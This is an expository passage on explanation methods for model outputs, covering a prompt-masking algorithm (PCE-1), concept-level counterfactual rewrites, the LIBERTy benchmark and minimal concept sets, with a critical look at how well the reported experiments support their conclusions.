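| Challenge | Their solution |
|---|---|
| A written answer isn't a single label. | A second classifier scores the answer for one property. |
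| Many earlier methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but the order and structure of text matter. | The investigator chooses suitable units, such as words or sentences, and leaves them in order. |
| The result depends on what replaces the hidden parts and on how the search proceeds. | The method is flexible about both, and the experiments replace hidden parts with underscores. |
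| The same prompt produces different answers. | The method runs each prompt many times and combines the scores. |

For example, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories had negative sentiment, but some were positive. After they removed "horrible", the average sentiment became positive, although many stories were still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains why the average was negative, but it doesn't explain every negative story.

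Their algorithm, PCE-1, works as follows.

1. Run the full prompt several times and combine the classifier's scores into one number, such as the share of toxic answers.
2. Stop if this number doesn't exceed a chosen threshold, because there is nothing to explain.
3. Mask each part of the prompt separately, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Report every part whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
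5. Combine the remaining parts into pairs and larger groups, starting with the smallest groups and the most promising scores.
6. Report each group that works, and skip any larger group that contains it.
7. Stop after finding enough explanations or running out of time.

The method finds sets of words or sentences whose masking changes the result, so in the terms used here it searches for minimal necessary sets. Despite its name, it doesn't rewrite the prompt. It avoids the trivial-negation objection because it never inserts "not". But it also can't identify something missing from the prompt, and it can split a phrase such as "not safe".

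### What the experiments found

Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B.

| Property of the answer | Prompts | Parts masked | Runs per test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning politics | News headlines | Words | 10 | 5 right-leaning answers in 10 |
| Toxicity | Unfinished texts, some known to lead to toxic answers | Words | 100 | 5 toxic answers in 100 |
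| Negative sentiment | Long story prompts | Sentences | 10 | An average score of 0 |

The explanations were short, averaging 1.04 to 1.15 words in the first two experiments and about two sentences in the third. Some are hard to interpret. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", OLMo wrote a right-leaning article in eight runs out of ten. Masking "Trump" reduced this to none, which seems reasonable, but masking "to", which has no obvious political meaning, reduced it to one.

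OLMo may be reacting to the underscores and writing a different kind of text whenever a headline has a gap. The program returned five single words for this headline, which was its maximum. The scores for all ten words would show whether masking any of them had a similar effect.

With so few runs, chance can also produce false explanations. Suppose a model writes a right-leaning article 60% of the time and masking a word makes no difference. The score would still fall below five in ten about 17% of the time, so masking each word of a ten-word headline in turn would produce one or two false explanations on average. Chance is unlikely to account for a drop as large as OLMo's, but it could easily account for smaller ones.

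Even a correct explanation may not apply to a slightly different prompt. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a loan applicant what to change. She assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not. Similarly, someone who removes "horrible" from one prompt could wrongly assume that the edit will have the same effect on a longer version.

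Goethals and colleagues therefore tested whether the words they found mattered in other headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how often they appeared in headlines, and chose 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for random ones. This is fairly good evidence that the words are associated with right-leaning articles, although the headlines may also have differed in subject.

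They then replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", and the figure fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. They did not also replace words at random, so it isn't clear how much of this drop came from choosing the right words. They made a similar comparison in the sentiment experiment, where paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28, and paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement there seems to have come from paraphrasing itself.

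The toxicity test was also inconclusive. New prompts containing words from the explanations led to toxic answers 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for words chosen at random from the worst prompts. The results varied far too much between prompts for such a small difference to be meaningful.

The method may find no explanation when a model behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains. Goethals and colleagues point out that this can be informative, since it suggests that a political bias comes from the model itself. But the method may also find nothing because the search ran out of time, as it did for a few of the story prompts.

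### Changing a concept instead of a word

A concept is a property that a person can recognise in a text, such as "the reviewer had a bad experience with the service". An investigator can ask a language model to rewrite the text so that only this property changes. For example, "The food was superb, but nobody came to our table for an hour" might become "The food was superb, and a waiter came to our table at once". No single word in the first version expresses the complaint, so it would be hard to isolate by masking.

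The effect of the concept on this text is the change in the output, f(x′) − f(x), where f is now the probability of a label. If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.35 to 0.90, the effect is 0.55. The average effect over many reviews estimates how much the concept affects the model's output in general.

The difficulty is making sure that the edit changes only the chosen concept. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) have the model that rewrites the text also rate every concept before and after the rewrite. The rewrite passes if the chosen concept has changed as intended and no more than one or two others have changed. If it fails, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times.

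In one of their medical examples, the original text is "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". The goal is to reduce sensitivity to light, and a possible rewrite is "I feel a strong headache since this morning". This removes the mention of light but adds when the headache began, which could also affect a diagnosis. If time isn't on the list of concepts, the test can't detect the change.

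### A benchmark with known effects

Researchers can judge a concept explanation more easily if they control how the texts are produced. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) provides three collections for this purpose. The first contains forum posts by people with migraine, sinusitis or influenza, the second personal statements by job applicants, and the third interviews for predicting workplace violence.

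They began each collection with a causal model of at least eight concepts. The causal model assigns a value to each concept, and a language model then writes a matching text. To change a concept, the researchers intervene to set its value and keep all the random influences the same. The change can spread to other concepts. For instance, if education affects work experience, changing an applicant's education may also change the jobs in the new statement. The measured effect includes these further changes, whereas a rewrite that keeps all the other concepts fixed would capture only the direct effect.

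The true effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs for the two texts. Toker and colleagues check how close an explanation comes to this effect and introduce a second measure, order-faithfulness, that depends only on how the effects are ranked. Suppose changing an applicant's education raises the probability of a good rating by 0.30, while changing volunteering raises it by 0.10. An explanation method that scores them 8 and 5 gets the order right, even though its scores aren't probabilities. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that the method gets right.

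Toker and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on five models. Matching methods did best overall. They look for an existing text that differs in the chosen concept but is otherwise similar, then compare the model's outputs for the two texts. They worked best when they measured similarity with a model trained on the same collection. Even so, the researchers found substantial room for improvement.

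In the benchmark, concepts such as race had very little effect on GPT-4o, possibly because of later training against bias. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o would therefore give race little weight, even where race had an effect in the causal model behind the texts.

A language model wrote all the texts, so the results may not hold for texts that people write. The researchers say that their causal models are plausible but not meant to match the real world. This matters less for comparing explanation methods than it would for studying hiring or disease.

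### Graphs and minimal sets of concepts

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues draw a causal graph from the text, through a set of concepts, to the model's answer, rather than only estimating separate effects. The model being explained proposes the concepts and records which answers each one supports. For a medical text, it might record that a headache supports both migraine and sinusitis. It then rewrites the texts many times to produce rare combinations of concepts, and a separate algorithm infers the graph's arrows.

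When they applied this to three language models, the models used similar concepts on artificial texts, but each used its own on natural texts. The concepts with arrows leading to a node in the graph also predicted that node better than other sets of concepts did.

This is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning than it may appear. Each concept's value records which answers it supports, so we should expect the concepts to predict the answer. The model also supplies these values when asked, but that doesn't prove it used them to reach its answer. The researchers acknowledge that there is no known correct graph to compare with.

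Another approach uses minimal sets of concepts instead of pixels. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve an image's label when they erase any or all of the other concepts from the network's internal representation, and for minimal sets whose erasure changes the label.

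For some photographs of ships, "harbour" was enough for the classifier to give the label. This explanation is easier to understand than a scattered set of pixels, and it suggests that the classifier relied partly on the setting. A few short explanations covered most of the images in each group the researchers studied.

To make the search practical, Canizales and colleagues assume that sufficiency is monotone, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original label. With 20 concepts, this assumption reduces the number of tests needed to check whether one is sufficient from 2¹⁹, or 524,288, to one. They report evidence that the assumption suits their image models.

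Even if the effects of the concepts added up, it would often fail for reviews, as it did for the text "bad, dreadful, lovely". But when effects add up, a minimal set never includes anything that counts against the label. Using concepts could therefore prevent the error that put "bad" in the explanation of the toy review's label, as long as no concept reverses another.

### Does a concept solve the negation problem?

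A concept such as "negative view of the service" includes the effect of "not". "The staff were not helpful", "The staff were hardly helpful" and "Nobody I met on the staff was helpful" all express it, so an explanation that uses the concept doesn't have to connect a negation with a distant word. Concepts also weaken the trivial-negation objection. Putting "I wish I could say that" before a whole review could reverse every opinion in it, but a limit on side effects would rule out that edit because it changes too many concepts.

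The drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts and decide which texts express them. If the list contains "service" and "food" but not "irony", the explanation may miss the reason for a label. Using the explained model to do this doesn't remove the problem, because a model that classifies "not helpful" as praise may also label the review as positive about service. That label might accurately describe how the model processes the text, but a user who sees only the concept would assume that the reviewer had praised the staff.

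The rewriting model can also reintroduce negation. To remove sensitivity to light from the headache example, it can either leave out the light or write, "The light doesn't make it worse." In the second case, a diagnosing model that ignores the negation may give the same diagnosis as before, so the measured effect of light would be close to zero. An investigator who ran only that version might conclude that light didn't matter to the diagnosis. Running both versions would reveal this mistake, because if leaving out the light changes the diagnosis but denying it doesn't, the model used the light and probably missed the negation.
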